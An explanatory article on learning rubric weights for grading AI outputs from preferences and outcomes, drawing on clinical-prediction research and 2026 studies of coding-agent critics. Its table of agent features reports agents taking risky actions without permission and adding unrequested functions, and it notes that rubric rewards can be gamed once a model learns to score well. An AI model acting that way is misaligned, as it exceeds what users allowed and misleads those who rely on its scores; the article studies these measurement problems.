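# Learning the weights of rubric items from preferences and outcomes

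## Rubric scores, weights and the case for fitting them

A rubric is a written list of items against which a grader scores a piece of work. Teachers mark exam answers with rubrics, and AI developers use them to score what language models write. Each item describes one thing that a good answer does (or that a bad one does), for example "states when to seek emergency care". The grader gives the answer a score on every item, often simply 1 if it meets the item and 0 if it does not, and a formula turns these item scores into one number. The usual formula is a weighted sum:

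$$s(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, v_k(y)$$

where $y$ is the answer, $v_k(y)$ its score on item $k$, $K$ the number of items and $w_k$ the weight of item $k$. Often the experts who write a rubric also choose its weights. The alternative is to fit them, which means collecting a target, such as records of which of two answers a judge preferred, and searching for the weights whose scores predict that target best.

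### How one weight reverses a ranking

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a parent's chest pain, and a rubric of four items scores two answers.

| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States when to seek emergency care | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains the likely causes correctly | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Asks which medicines the parent takes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | 1 | 1 |

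Answer A scores 5 + 2 = 7 and answer B scores 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, so A ranks first. Now lower the weight on emergency care from 5 to 3 and leave the rest alone. A falls to 5, B stays at 6, and the order flips. Subtracting one score from the other gives the exact tipping point:

$$s(A) - s(B) = w_{\text{emergency}} - 3 - 1$$

Answer A scores higher only if the emergency item weighs more than 4. The plain-language item doesn't affect their order, because both answers meet it. In any rubric of this form, an item's weight affects the order of two answers only if they differ on that item, so a preference between two answers gives no direct information about the weight of an item on which they tie.

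Weights can also be negative, for items that describe a fault. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for grading with rubrics, divides the weighted sum by the total of the positive weights and then limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. The division does not change the order of two answers to the same question, but the limit can make answers of different quality tie, because every answer whose penalties exceed its credits scores 0.

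### Language models as graders, and rubric scores as rewards

People are slow to check thousands of answers item by item, so developers commonly use an LLM judge, a large language model that scores items or compares whole answers. In *Autorubric* the judge sees one item per request, because a model that grades several items together tends to conflate them. The judge still makes mistakes, and an item's weight multiplies the judge's score even when that score is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch tested one judge, Gemini-3-Flash, on RiceChem, a collection of 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions that people had graded on 27 items. The judge matched the human grade on 78.0% of 819 item decisions, and on 80.7% when its instructions included five graded examples.

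AI developers use rubrics to evaluate and train models on tasks that a program can't check. A program can check whether a sum is right or whether code runs, but it can't check advice about chest pain in that way. A rubric breaks the advice into points that a judge can verify, and the results are combined into a score. Evaluators use this score to rank models. Trainers can use it as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the model writes several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A bad weight therefore misranks some answers in an evaluation and changes what the model learns to write in training. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the same kind of rubric reward but different weights. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that compares answers to general instructions, rose from 16.7%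 to 19.1% with equal weights and to 23.5% with weights based on a language model's judgment of importance (both after an adjustment for answer length).

### Four sources of weights

Experts can set the weights by hand. In ResearcherBench, a rubric collection described by Rao and Callison-Burch, experienced AI researchers wrote 931 items for 65 research questions and gave each item a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (core finding).

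The simplest method is to give every item the same weight and decide only whether it counts for or against the answer. Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented question about the capital of France. An answer that names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing line scores higher than one that correctly names Paris. Overlapping items cause a similar problem, because three items that reward the same recommendation count it three times.

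A developer can also use a language model to judge how important the items are. Yang and colleagues tested this against preference labels, which record which of two answers a judge preferred. When they prompted GPT-4.1 for all the weights at once, the resulting scores agreed with the labels slightly less often than equally weighted scores did on two of six benchmarks. In their own method, the model compares two items at a time, in both orders, and picks the one that matters more for the prompt. A standard matrix calculation then turns these choices into weights. With item scores unchanged, the newly weighted scores agreed with the labels more often than equally weighted scores did on all six benchmarks, by between 1.3 and 4.2 percentage points. However, Yang and colleagues chose two of the method's settings separately for each benchmark. They also gave half credit for ties, which equal weights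 produce whenever two answers meet the same number of items, so some of the gain may come from breaking ties.

Those weights are not computed from preference labels, though the labels may have played a part in choosing the settings. Like expert weights, they express an opinion about importance, and the labels are used to test that opinion. Fitting instead computes the weights from the target. In a small, clean example, RiceChem's published data contained the item grades and the teaching assistants' total scores but no weights, so Rao and Callison-Burch ran a least-squares regression of the totals on the item grades. The estimated weights were close to whole numbers, and for three of the four questions they accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in the totals. The regression had evidently recovered the points that the graders were adding up.

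### Clinical and mechanical combination

Psychologists argued about formulas and expert judgement long before language models existed. Paul Meehl set the terms of the debate in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which distinguished two ways of turning facts about a person, such as test scores, interview ratings and life history, into a prediction. In clinical combination, an expert weighs the facts mentally, perhaps after discussing them with colleagues. In mechanical combination, a fixed procedure such as an equation or a table combines them, and the same facts always give the same prediction. The distinction concerns how the facts are combined, not how they were gathered, so a mechanical rule can use quite subjective ratings.

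Grove and Meehl (1996) describe three of the early studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, and each study took its weights from a different source.

- In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted the parole outcomes of 3,000 offenders by counting how many of 21 favourable or unfavourable factors each man had, with equal weights. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.
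- Wittman, in 1941, predicted the results of electroshock therapy from 30 ratings, with weights that she set by judgement from earlier studies. Her scale was right for about 81% of 343 patients and the psychiatric staff for about 45%, if one pools the five outcome groups that Grove and Meehl list.
- Sarbin, in 1943, fitted a regression on two variables, an aptitude test and school grades, to predict the marks of college freshmen. Counsellors who had both variables, a good deal more information and an interview did about as well as the equation for women and worse for men.

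Wittman's scale was a rubric, though it wasn't called one. Psychiatrists rated its items, some of which were as vague as "anal-erotic vs. oral-erotic character", and an expert chose the weights, so only the addition was mechanical.

Meehl had about 20 such comparisons in 1954. Grove and Meehl later reported that the formula equalled or beat the expert in all of them, after they corrected one that Meehl had scored for the clinicians. In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled the studies on human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. The pool held 136 studies with 617 comparisons, according to Grove and Meehl, who reported the results in advance. They counted a study as favouring one side if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct predictions. By that rule, 64 studies favoured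 the formula, 8 favoured the clinicians and 64 were about even. The eight had nothing obvious in common. In most of the studies the clinicians had more information than the formula, and in none did they have less.

Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues did the same for hiring and university admission in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), using 25 samples from 17 studies. They measured each method by the correlation between its predictions and later outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For formulas with regression weights, they gave two corrected correlations. The population estimate is the correlation that the best possible weights would reach. The new-sample estimate, which is lower, is the correlation expected when weights estimated from one group are applied to another.

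| What the method predicts | Samples | Expert's overall judgement | Formula, population estimate | Formula, new-sample estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .28 | .44 | .40 |
| Advancement | 5 | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Training performance | 2 | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| Grade point average | 6 | .48 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic measures | 3 | .46 | .47 | .46 |

Later writers often repeat that formulas improve the prediction of job performance by more than 50%. That figure compares a correlation of .44 for formulas with .28 for human judgment. When weights are estimated once and then used on new applicants, the relevant correlation is .40, an improvement of about 43%, and there is no improvement in predicting advancement. Human judgment also predicted better than the formula in some individual samples. In a 1964 sample of 38 graduate students, faculty ratings correlated .74 with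 later success, compared with .54 for the formula.

Kuncel and colleagues think inconsistency is the most likely reason the experts did worse. The same assessor relies on past achievements for one candidate and on the interview for another, and these departures from the assessor's average weighting usually add error. They cite a review by Karelaia and Hogarth, which found that expert judgements contain little or no accurate insight beyond what a linear formula already captures. This explanation matters for rubrics because any fixed set of weights removes the inconsistency, even if the weights don't come from data.

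### Three separate comparisons

People who propose fitting rubric weights sometimes cite this record, but in doing so they conflate three comparisons. The first, which Meehl and his successors made, is between a fixed rule and an expert's overall judgement. The second is between fitted weights and expert weights on the same items and item scores. The third is between weights fitted to outcomes and weights fitted to judgements.

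There is strong evidence that a fixed rule predicts better than an overall judgement, but much of it involves no fitting. In 8 of the 25 samples that Kuncel and colleagues list, the formula gave each predictor the same weight. This was true of 5 of the 9 samples on job performance, where the advantage over experts was largest in absolute terms. In all five, the equally weighted sum beat the assessors, by .07 to .12 in correlation. An expert-written rubric is already a mechanical rule in Meehl's sense, so the evidence for such rules applies to it without any fitting, though the studies concerned parolees, patients and job applicants, and the judges were people. Anyone who replaces the rubric's expert weights with fitted ones has to show a further gain.

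The same literature offers only hints of that further gain. Grove and Meehl report that weighted linear formulas did best and that unweighted sums "do not seem to work as well". They add that optimised weights should do better, "though not necessarily by very much". This rests largely on a comparison across studies with different people and outcomes, and it compares optimised weights with no weights. For a rubric, the relevant comparison is with weights that an expert has thought about. Grove and Meehl remark that Wittman's judgemental weights were presumably not optimal, but that this hardly mattered with 30 variables. Equal weights are also harder to beat than one might expect, as later tests on rubrics confirm.

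Fitting weights may improve on expert judgment because regression accounts for overlap between items, which an expert who weighs them one at a time can easily count twice. But fitted weights are subject to sampling error, which can be large. In the advancement studies, the formulas correlated .50 with advancement in the samples that supplied their weights, but Kuncel and colleagues estimate .36 for a new sample, the same as the experts' correlation. Four of those five formulas used regression, on groups of 35 to 193 people. For training performance, both formulas used equal weights, so there was no error from estimating weights and the correlation stayed at .31. The risk of sampling error varies widely between rubrics. RiceChem has about 300 student answers for each question and at most eight items to weigh. ResearcherBench has a separate rubric for each question, with 14 items on average,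 and Rao and Callison-Burch graded three systems' answers to each question, which is too few to determine 14 weights.

Rubric weights in AI can usually be fitted only to preference labels or expert ratings, which are overall judgements of the kind that the actuarial rules in Meehl's case outperformed. Those rules, when their weights were fitted at all, were fitted to something recorded later, such as college marks. A rubric that predicts preference labels or expert ratings well agrees with the judges. It may also improve on them, since a formula fitted to an expert's own ratings often predicts outcomes better than the expert does, but only outcomes can show whether it has. Some of the older outcomes were themselves judgements. The job performance in Kuncel and colleagues' analysis consists largely of supervisors' ratings, and a staff meeting decided whether Wittman's patients had improved.

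The regression on RiceChem reproduced the graders' scores almost perfectly, but it would have done so just as well if the graders had given far too many points to the wrong step. Testing whether the points track an understanding of chemistry would require fitting the weights to a later outcome, such as the same students' results in their next course.

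## Fitting to observed outcomes

Sarbin took the weights of his equation from the marks that students later received. A developer who wants to fit a rubric this way needs an outcome, which is something that happens after the work is finished and that someone records without consulting the rubric. If a chatbot advises a patient who is leaving hospital, the patient's readmission a week later is an outcome. If the chatbot writes a program, the result of running the program's tests is an outcome. A doctor's rating of the advice isn't an outcome, even if it comes a month later, because it is another opinion about the same text.

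A software team's decision to accept a code change is harder to classify, because a person has judged the change. It is still an outcome in the sense above, because nobody added up item scores to reach it and the team bears the consequences, but it reflects some of the reviewer's errors.

### What makes an outcome usable

An outcome has to be relevant, meaning that better work should make a good outcome more likely. This is hard to ensure, because two outcomes of the same work can give one item opposite signs. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026) studied what senior surgeons say to trainees during operations. GPT-4o proposed six items and scored 4,210 remarks on each, from 1 to 5. The data also showed how the trainee reacted to each remark. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the reaction is more common when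 the item score is higher, and an asterisk marks a ratio that chance could explain.

| Item | Trainee changes what they are doing | Trainee replies |
|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | 1.24 | 0.88 |
| Actionability | 1.22 | 1.07 |
| Urgency | 1.11 | 1.02* |
| Clarity | 0.97* | 1.13 |
| Encouragement | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Reflection | 0.72 | 1.34 |

Weights fitted to the trainees' actions would probably penalise remarks that invite reflection, while weights fitted to their replies would reward those remarks. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that reflective remarks aim at longer-term insight, and that encouragement often confirms the trainee needn't change anything. Neither the actions nor the replies show whether the trainee learned something or the patient did better.

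The six scores also predicted some reactions better than others. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the reaction occurred gets a higher prediction than one where it didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.75 for trainees changing what they did and 0.60 for the trainer then disapproving. The predictions came from a random forest, which combines many decision trees and doesn't give each item a single weight.

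Some outcomes also take a long time to observe. A trainee reacts to a remark within seconds, but it can take months to see whether their skill has improved. By then an AI developer may have replaced the model whose answers the rubric scored, leaving weights fitted to mistakes that the new model no longer makes. A longer delay also gives other influences more time to affect the outcome. A patient's health after a year, for example, depends on much more than one conversation. Quick outcomes avoid both problems but usually measure something narrower.

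Coverage matters because most work leaves no recorded outcome, and the work that does is rarely a random sample. Someone who follows advice about chest pain and recovers has little reason to write back. A company that sends out only the answers that score well on its current rubric never learns what outcomes the others would have had, and if every answer it sends meets an item, it can't estimate that item's weight. Successes and failures must also both be common enough. In *scBench-Long* (2026), a benchmark of long analyses of single-cell biology data, AI agents reached a correct result in 125 of 1,068 runs, so a regression on a dozen items would have about ten successes per item.

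Finally, the credit or blame has to go to the right piece of work. The person with chest pain may have read the chatbot's answer and called a nurse. In programming, one code change can combine several sessions with an AI agent and the user's manual corrections. If all the sessions get the same label, a session that produced careless work gets credit for the user's corrections.

### Merged and surviving code

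Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, dealt with these problems in records of people working with OpenHands, a platform for AI coding agents. They split 38,241 conversations into 151,837 segments, each starting with a user's request and ending when the agent reports that it has finished.

OpenAI's o3 model then marked the segments for 24 behavioural features, which work like rubric items. Thirteen are faults of the agent, such as misunderstanding the user's goal, skipping tests or repeating a failed action. Nine describe the user's next message, such as a correction or a request to undo the work, and two describe infrastructure failures. Language models had proposed features that separated successful from unsuccessful sessions, and experts had merged and refined them. For each segment, o3 saw the transcript and the user's next message,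 if there was one, but not what later happened to the code, so knowledge of the outcome couldn't influence the item scores.

Wang and colleagues used two outcomes. The simpler is whether the team merged the pull request, which is a proposed set of edits to shared code. They had this label for 9,750 segments, or 6%. The label measures credit poorly because every segment linked to a pull request gets the same label, even if the user or a later segment replaced all of that segment's code.

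To assign credit more precisely, they defined code survival, the share of a segment's code that is still there in the merged version:

$$\text{survival}(s_i) = \frac{\sum_{c \in C_i} \text{lines in final}(c)}{\sum_{c \in C_i} \text{total lines}(c)}$$

Here $C_i$ is the set of commits (saved batches of edits) that came from segment $s_i$, and a commit's lines are those it added or modified. Suppose an agent saves one commit of 40 lines and another of 60, and the merged version keeps all 40 lines of the first and 20 of the second. Survival is then 60/100, or 0.6.

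Only 5,349 segments, about 4%, have a survival label. Wang and colleagues labelled a segment only if the record clearly showed that it had created a commit, so a segment in which the agent just explained something has no label. The survival measure also stops at the merge, so code with a bug that someone finds a week later still counts as surviving. The calculation matches lines by file as well as text, so a line that the user moves unchanged to another file counts as lost.

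#### How the features relate to success

Before training anything, Wang and colleagues compared success rates with and without each feature:

$$\Delta = P(\text{success} \mid \text{feature present}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{feature absent})$$

They did this for real use and for two benchmarks, SWE-bench and SWE-Gym, where success means the agent's code passes a set of tests. On the benchmarks, success rates were about 15 to 21 percentage points lower when one of the core failures (incomplete code and too little testing, debugging or analysis) was present. In real use, the differences were smaller and depended on the proxy. For example, user corrections and requests to undo work were more strongly related to code survival than to merging. The table gives some of the differences in percentage points, again with an asterisk where chance could explain them.

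| Feature | Real use | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | +1* | −21 | −21 |
| Too little testing | −1* | −21 | −14 |
| Misunderstood the user's goal | −5 | −25 | −16 |
| Repeated a failed action | +6 | −20 | −19 |
| Took risky actions without permission | +5 | +19* | 0* |
| Added unrequested functions | +4 | −2* | −5 |
| User asked to undo the work | −13 | n/a | n/a |

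Wang and colleagues write that the same faults generally remain negatively associated with success in real use, but in their figures, agents that repeated failed actions, took risks without permission or added things nobody had asked for did slightly better. Setting weights from these differences would reward that behaviour.

The most likely explanation is that things other than quality affect the outcomes. Long, ambitious tasks give an agent more chances to get stuck, and users may be more determined to see them merged. An unrequested function also counts as surviving code if nobody deletes it. Nobody has tested these explanations. Each difference is also for a single feature, so a regression on all 24 together could change some of the signs.

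The request to undo work has the largest reliable difference in real use, but it is a doubtful rubric item. Undoing work is one way code fails to survive, so the item partly measures the outcome it is supposed to predict. A grader also can't score it until the user has seen the work and replied.

#### Training a critic

Wang and colleagues used the outcomes to train a critic, a neural network that reads the transcript of a segment and predicts whether it will succeed. The critic started from Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Some versions also learned to predict the 24 features as extra supervision, which made use of the roughly 95% of segments that had features but no outcome. The critic's score isn't a weighted sum of the features, so the method doesn't re-estimate the points of an expert rubric or produce weights that an expert could inspect.

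The next table compares the main versions. The AUC is measured on data from real use, and each critic is tested on the outcome it was meant to predict. The last column shows how often the critic chose a successful attempt from eight on SWE-bench, counting only the 148 tasks that had both successful and failed attempts.

| Outcome | Training data | AUC in real use | Success when picking one of eight |
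|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | Benchmark only | 0.48 | 45.6% |
| Merge | Merge labels | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merge | Merge labels and features | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival | Benchmark only | 0.45 | 45.6% |
| Survival | Survival labels | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival | Survival labels and features | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| None | Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

Critics trained only on benchmark attempts predicted real outcomes no better than chance. Passing tests and satisfying a team are evidently different enough that a developer can't assume a critic fitted to one will work for the other.

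Wang and colleagues conclude from their critics' AUCs that survival is a better training signal than merges, but the AUCs support this less strongly than they appear to. With features, the critic trained on survival reached 0.69 and the one trained on merges reached 0.58. Without features, they reached 0.65 and 0.64, so almost all of the gap appears only in joint training. The two critics also predicted different outcomes on different sets of segments. A higher AUC shows that survival was easier to predict from a transcript, which doesn't make it a better measure of good work. The argument from credit is stronger, since survival at least depends on what happened to the segment's own code.

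In real use, joint training raised the AUC for survival from 0.65 to 0.69 but lowered the AUC for merges from 0.64 to 0.58. The survival result also depended on how Wang and colleagues coded the label. The AUC was 0.69 when only complete survival counted as success, 0.54 when half was enough, and 0.51 when the critic predicted the exact fraction.

The clear gains came on SWE-bench, where adding the features, with survival as the outcome, raised the success rate from 63.6% to 73.8%, or about 15 more of the 148 tasks. The critic trained without the features did well at choosing among attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 but worse than chance with Claude Opus 4.5, while the critic trained with them beat chance on both. Learning to recognise faults such as incomplete edits may have kept the critic from relying on patterns specific to one model. Success on SWE-bench means passing tests, however, so these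 gains don't show that the features help to predict what users keep.

Finally, Wang and colleagues used the outcomes to choose training examples for a larger coding model. The model solved 46.6% of SWE-bench tasks before this training, 47.8% after training on segments that the critic rated highly, and 50.4% after training on segments whose code had survived in full, so actual outcomes, where available, were more useful for choosing examples than the critic's predictions.

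### Weights fitted to passing tests

Few studies estimate the weights of rubric items from task success. More often, researchers check an existing rubric against success without changing its weights. *APeB* (2026), a benchmark for personalised AI agents, notes that evaluators usually validate rubric scores by their agreement with human judgments. It instead compares its rubric scores with the agents' task success, and finds that more successful models had higher scores. The result was more mixed in *scBench-Long*, where the top tenth of runs by rubric score contained 47 successes, about four times the number expected by chance, but more than half of all successful runs fell outside that tenth. Other researchers use success to train the model that writes the rubric, as in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026).

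*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) fits the weights directly, as part of a method for judging coding attempts before they finish. For each task, GPT-5.6 Sol compared earlier attempts that had different test results, wrote a rubric and proposed weights. A cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored the attempts on every item. Yao and colleagues found that the items were usually sensible, but the proposed weights often overemphasised secondary behaviour and gave too little weight to the task's central failure.

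They therefore kept the items and scores fixed and searched for better weights. They took pairs of attempts at the same task with different test results, and looked for the weights that gave the better attempt the higher score in as many pairs as possible. The search changed one weight at a time, gave at most six items a nonzero weight, and then tried swapping items in and out. To keep the result from depending on single errors by the judge, they averaged over 200 copies of the data, each with one score in five moved up or down a step.

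The fitted weights ranked 72.88% of 3,410 held-out pairs correctly, compared with 66.41% for the proposed weights. This gain is larger than most changes of weights produce, but the test was lenient. Yao and colleagues split the pairs into two groups, not the attempts, so the same attempt could appear in both. Weights fitted to score attempt A above attempt B can therefore also help rank A against C in a held-out pair. GPT-5.6 Sol had also written the items from these same attempts, with access to their test results.

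Yao and colleagues then used the rubrics to train a model, which was a harder test. On 21,938 pairs of new attempts, the rubric scores agreed with the test results 60.9% of the time, counting ties as wrong. They warn against comparing this figure directly with the earlier one, because the model's behaviour changes during training. Still, a developer would use the weights on new attempts, and 60.9% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The fit also produces separate weights for each task, so it needs a supply of past attempts at that task.

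The same paper reports a test of Wang and colleagues' features without the trained critic. Language-model judges applied the features as an ordinary rubric and chose one of eight attempts. For one coding model, 58.4% of the chosen attempts succeeded, compared with 58.6% for a random choice. For the other, the figures were 62.0% and 64.5%. Features that are individually clearly related to success can evidently still be useless for choosing between attempts at the same task. Either the judges scored the features badly or the features needed better weights, but the test doesn't show which.

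### When the rubric is already in the target

A target can look like an outcome and still contain the rubric. Suppose graders compute each total by adding up the written points $p_k$ for the items that an answer meets:

$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \, v_k$$

A least-squares regression of $T$ on the item scores must return $w_k = p_k$, as long as no item is an exact linear combination of the others. The fit is perfect because the rubric contaminates the target, so it provides no evidence about whether the points are well chosen.

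The regression by Rao and Callison-Burch on the exam totals in RiceChem is a real case. On the question about ionization energies, it gave seven items weights between 0.95 and 1.03 and the eighth, a full explanation, a weight of 1.97. It fit three of the four questions almost perfectly, with an R squared (the share of variation explained) of at least 0.985, because of how the graders computed the totals.

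On the remaining question, about hybrid orbitals, R squared was only 0.542. Graders gave 13 students the full 9 marks for the answer as a whole and left every item marked false. The regression has no constant term, so it predicts zero for those answers whatever the weights are. They lower R squared but don't affect the weights, which still came out at 1.00 or 2.00. Rao and Callison-Burch name a second cause, manual adjustments of one or two points to 51 of the 298 answers, but their equation subtracts the adjustments before fitting. The low R squared doesn't make these totals a more independent target than those for the other questions.

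Contamination can also be partial. If a course's final mark is half rubric total and half exam result, the fitted weights will lie exactly halfway between the written points and the weights the exam alone would have given, because least squares is linear in the target. The fitted weights will look more like the expert's than the evidence justifies.

Fitting weights to a verdict can be circular in the same way. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) tests several alternative weightings, including one that weights each component by its correlation with a verdict called ACCEPT. But ACCEPT is a rule applied to the average rubric score and the share of automated checks that a report passes. The correlations therefore depend on how the rule uses each component and how much the component varies, not on any client's decision.

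This problem is hardest to spot when people see the rubric score before they act. If a team looks at a critic's score when deciding which changes to merge, its merges will partly follow the critic, and a later fit to those merges will seem to confirm the critic. Collecting some outcomes from people who haven't seen the scores addresses this. If that isn't possible, a developer should at least find out how each target was produced. Suspiciously round fitted weights or an R squared close to 1 are good reasons to check.

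### Candidate outcomes in four fields

The table lists outcomes an organisation could plausibly record, including a few that the studies above used. If a rubric item affects only what an outcome leaves out, fitting to that outcome will give the item a weight near zero, however important it is.

| Field | Outcome | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | The program passes its tests | Requirements that nobody wrote a test for, and how easy the code is to maintain |
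| Coding | The team merges the pull request | Which session or person did the good work, and bugs found after the merge |
| Coding | The code survives to the merged version | Explanations and other help that produces no code, and faults that nobody has noticed |
| Customer service | The customer doesn't raise the same problem again within a month | Customers who gave up or went to a competitor |
| Customer service | The customer renews the contract | The effect of a single conversation, as opposed to price and the product itself |
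| Medicine | The patient avoids readmission for 30 days | Deaths at home, care at other hospitals and harm that appears later |
| Medicine | The cost of the patient's later care | Illness that went untreated |
| Teaching | The student's marks in the next course | Students who dropped out, and anything the next course doesn't examine |
| Teaching | A trainee surgeon acts on a remark | Whether the action was right, and whether the trainee remembers it at the next operation |

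## Fitting to experts' overall judgements and preferences

Much of the work that developers score with rubrics never has a usable outcome. Developers can still ask experts to rate whole answers, or to pick the better of two, and fit the weights to those judgements. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, proposed such a method for psychologists who had no record of outcomes. To apply it to a rubric, developers have an expert give a few hundred answers an overall rating and a grader score the same answers on every item, then regress the ratings on the item scores to get the weights. The resulting formula is a model of the expert. Psychologists call this method judgmental bootstrapping (unrelated to the statistical resampling technique) because the formula can predict outcomes better than the expert whose ratings it was fitted to.

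### The lens model equation

The lens model equation, which Tucker put in its usual form in 1964, shows how a copy can beat the original. Call the outcome $Y_e$ and the expert's judgement $Y_s$, and regress both on the same item scores. Each regression splits its variable into a part that a weighted sum of the items predicts and a residual that it doesn't:

$$Y_e = \hat{Y}_e + \varepsilon_e, \qquad Y_s = \hat{Y}_s + \varepsilon_s$$

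Now rescale $Y_e$ and $Y_s$ so that each has a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is then the same as their covariance, which has four terms. Two of them vanish, because a least-squares residual is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the items. What remains is the covariance of the two predicted parts plus the covariance of the two residuals:

$$r_a = G \, R_e \, R_s + C \sqrt{1 - R_e^2} \, \sqrt{1 - R_s^2}$$

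- $r_a$ is the expert's accuracy, meaning the correlation between judgement and outcome.
- $R_e$ is the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the items, so it measures how predictable the outcome is.
- $R_s$ is the correlation between the expert's judgements and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It measures how consistently the expert applies one set of weights.
- $G$ is the correlation between those two weighted sums, and measures how well the expert's weights match the best ones.
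- $C$ is the correlation between the two residuals.

If $C$ is zero, accuracy is just the product of the other three. Suppose $R_e$ is 0.6, $R_s$ is 0.7 and $G$ is 0.8.

| What makes the prediction | Formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | $G \times R_e \times R_s$ | 0.34 |
| The model of the expert | $G \times R_e$ | 0.48 |
| The best weights for the outcome | $R_e$ | 0.60 |

The model gains 0.14 because it applies the same weights every time, which is equivalent to setting $R_s$ to 1. It still falls 0.12 short of the best weights because it reproduces the expert's mistakes about what matters. For example, if a doctor overrates plain language, so will a model fitted to their ratings, however many ratings they give. More ratings do reduce the effect of inconsistency, because random variation in the ratings makes the fitted weights less precise but doesn't bias them. Pooling several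 experts averages out their individual errors but not the misconceptions they share.

A rule fitted to a small number of outcomes won't reach the 0.60 ceiling. Browne's 1975 approximation for regression weights gives an expected accuracy of about 0.48 on new cases when there are ten items and 40 outcomes. A developer with so few outcomes would do just as well with a model of the expert, provided it was fitted to enough of the expert's ratings.

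A high $G$ doesn't guarantee that the weights are right, either. Suppose that outcomes depend only on whether an answer explains the causes correctly, while the expert rewards only a confident tone. If the scores on those two items correlate at 0.9, $G$ is also 0.9, although both weights are wrong. The mistake does little harm while confidence and correctness remain strongly correlated, but that correlation may weaken when a model learns to write answers that score well.

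### What the expert notices beyond the items

The term with $C$ covers everything that the weighted sum leaves out. Suppose a chatbot recommends a painkiller to someone who has mentioned taking a blood thinner. No rubric item covers the drug interaction, but a doctor spots it and lowers the rating. If answers like this also lead to worse outcomes, the two residuals are positively correlated, so $C$ is positive. Spotting the interaction adds to the doctor's accuracy but not to the model's. $C$ also rises if the doctor combines the items in some valid way that a sum can't express, such as ignoring good style when the facts are wrong.

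Goldberg subtracted the expert's accuracy from the model's to find out when each one wins. Rearranged, his result is that the model predicts better as long as

$$C < \frac{G R_e}{\sqrt{1 - R_e^2}} \sqrt{\frac{1 - R_s}{1 + R_s}}$$

In the example above, the right-hand side is 0.25. It would drop to 0.14 with a more consistent expert, whose $R_s$ was 0.9, because the model would have less inconsistency to remove. In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981), Colin Camerer concluded that modelling improves judgements slightly in almost any realistic task.

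Even on a complex task, a linear model of a person's judgements can be more accurate than the person. Goldberg describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to judge shapes by size, shape and colour, under a rule that was deliberately non-additive. By the end of training, one participant's judgements correlated 0.84 with the correct values, while a linear model of those judgements correlated 0.89.

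$R_s$ needs careful reading for the same reason. A low value can mean that the expert is erratic, or that the expert follows a steady policy that the items don't capture. Asking the expert to rate some answers twice helps to tell these apart. If the repeated ratings correlate at 0.49, no formula can correlate with a single rating above 0.7 (the square root of 0.49), so an $R_s$ of 0.7 means that the weighted sum captures everything repeatable in the ratings. If they correlate at 0.8, the limit is 0.89, and an $R_s$ of 0.7 means that the weighted sum misses something systematic. The answers with the largest residuals are then a good place to look for new items.

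### Tests of models against experts

Goldberg's own test used profiles from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, for 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated every profile from least to most psychotic, and Goldberg regressed each psychologist's ratings on the 11 scale scores in the profile. The table gives correlations with the diagnosis.

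| Predictor | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Best linear weights for these patients | .46 |
| Simple actuarial formula | .44 |
| Most accurate model of one psychologist | .43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | .39 |
| Average rating of all 29 | .35 |
| Model of that average | .33 |
| Typical model | .31 |
| Typical psychologist | .28 |

The model beat its psychologist in 86% of cases. When Goldberg built each model from about 86 patients and tested it on the other 775, it still did so 72% of the time. The advantage therefore wasn't merely a result of testing the models on the same patients used to fit their weights.

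Modelling raised the typical psychologist's accuracy by only .03, while the actuarial formula beat the psychologist by .16. That formula simply added three of the scales and subtracted two, all with equal weight. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the psychologists' weights, which a model of their judgements preserves. The diagnosis was itself a clinical judgement, so the comparison doesn't show which method was closest to the truth about the patients.

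In Goldberg's data, averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings worked better than modelling one typical psychologist. Modelling the average added nothing, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. However, averaging requires all 29 people to rate every new case. For a rubric, the sensible compromise is to have several experts rate one set of answers, fit the weights to their average ratings, and use the formula from then on. Choosing the single best expert instead would be hard without outcomes, since the psychologists' consistency was unrelated to their accuracy.

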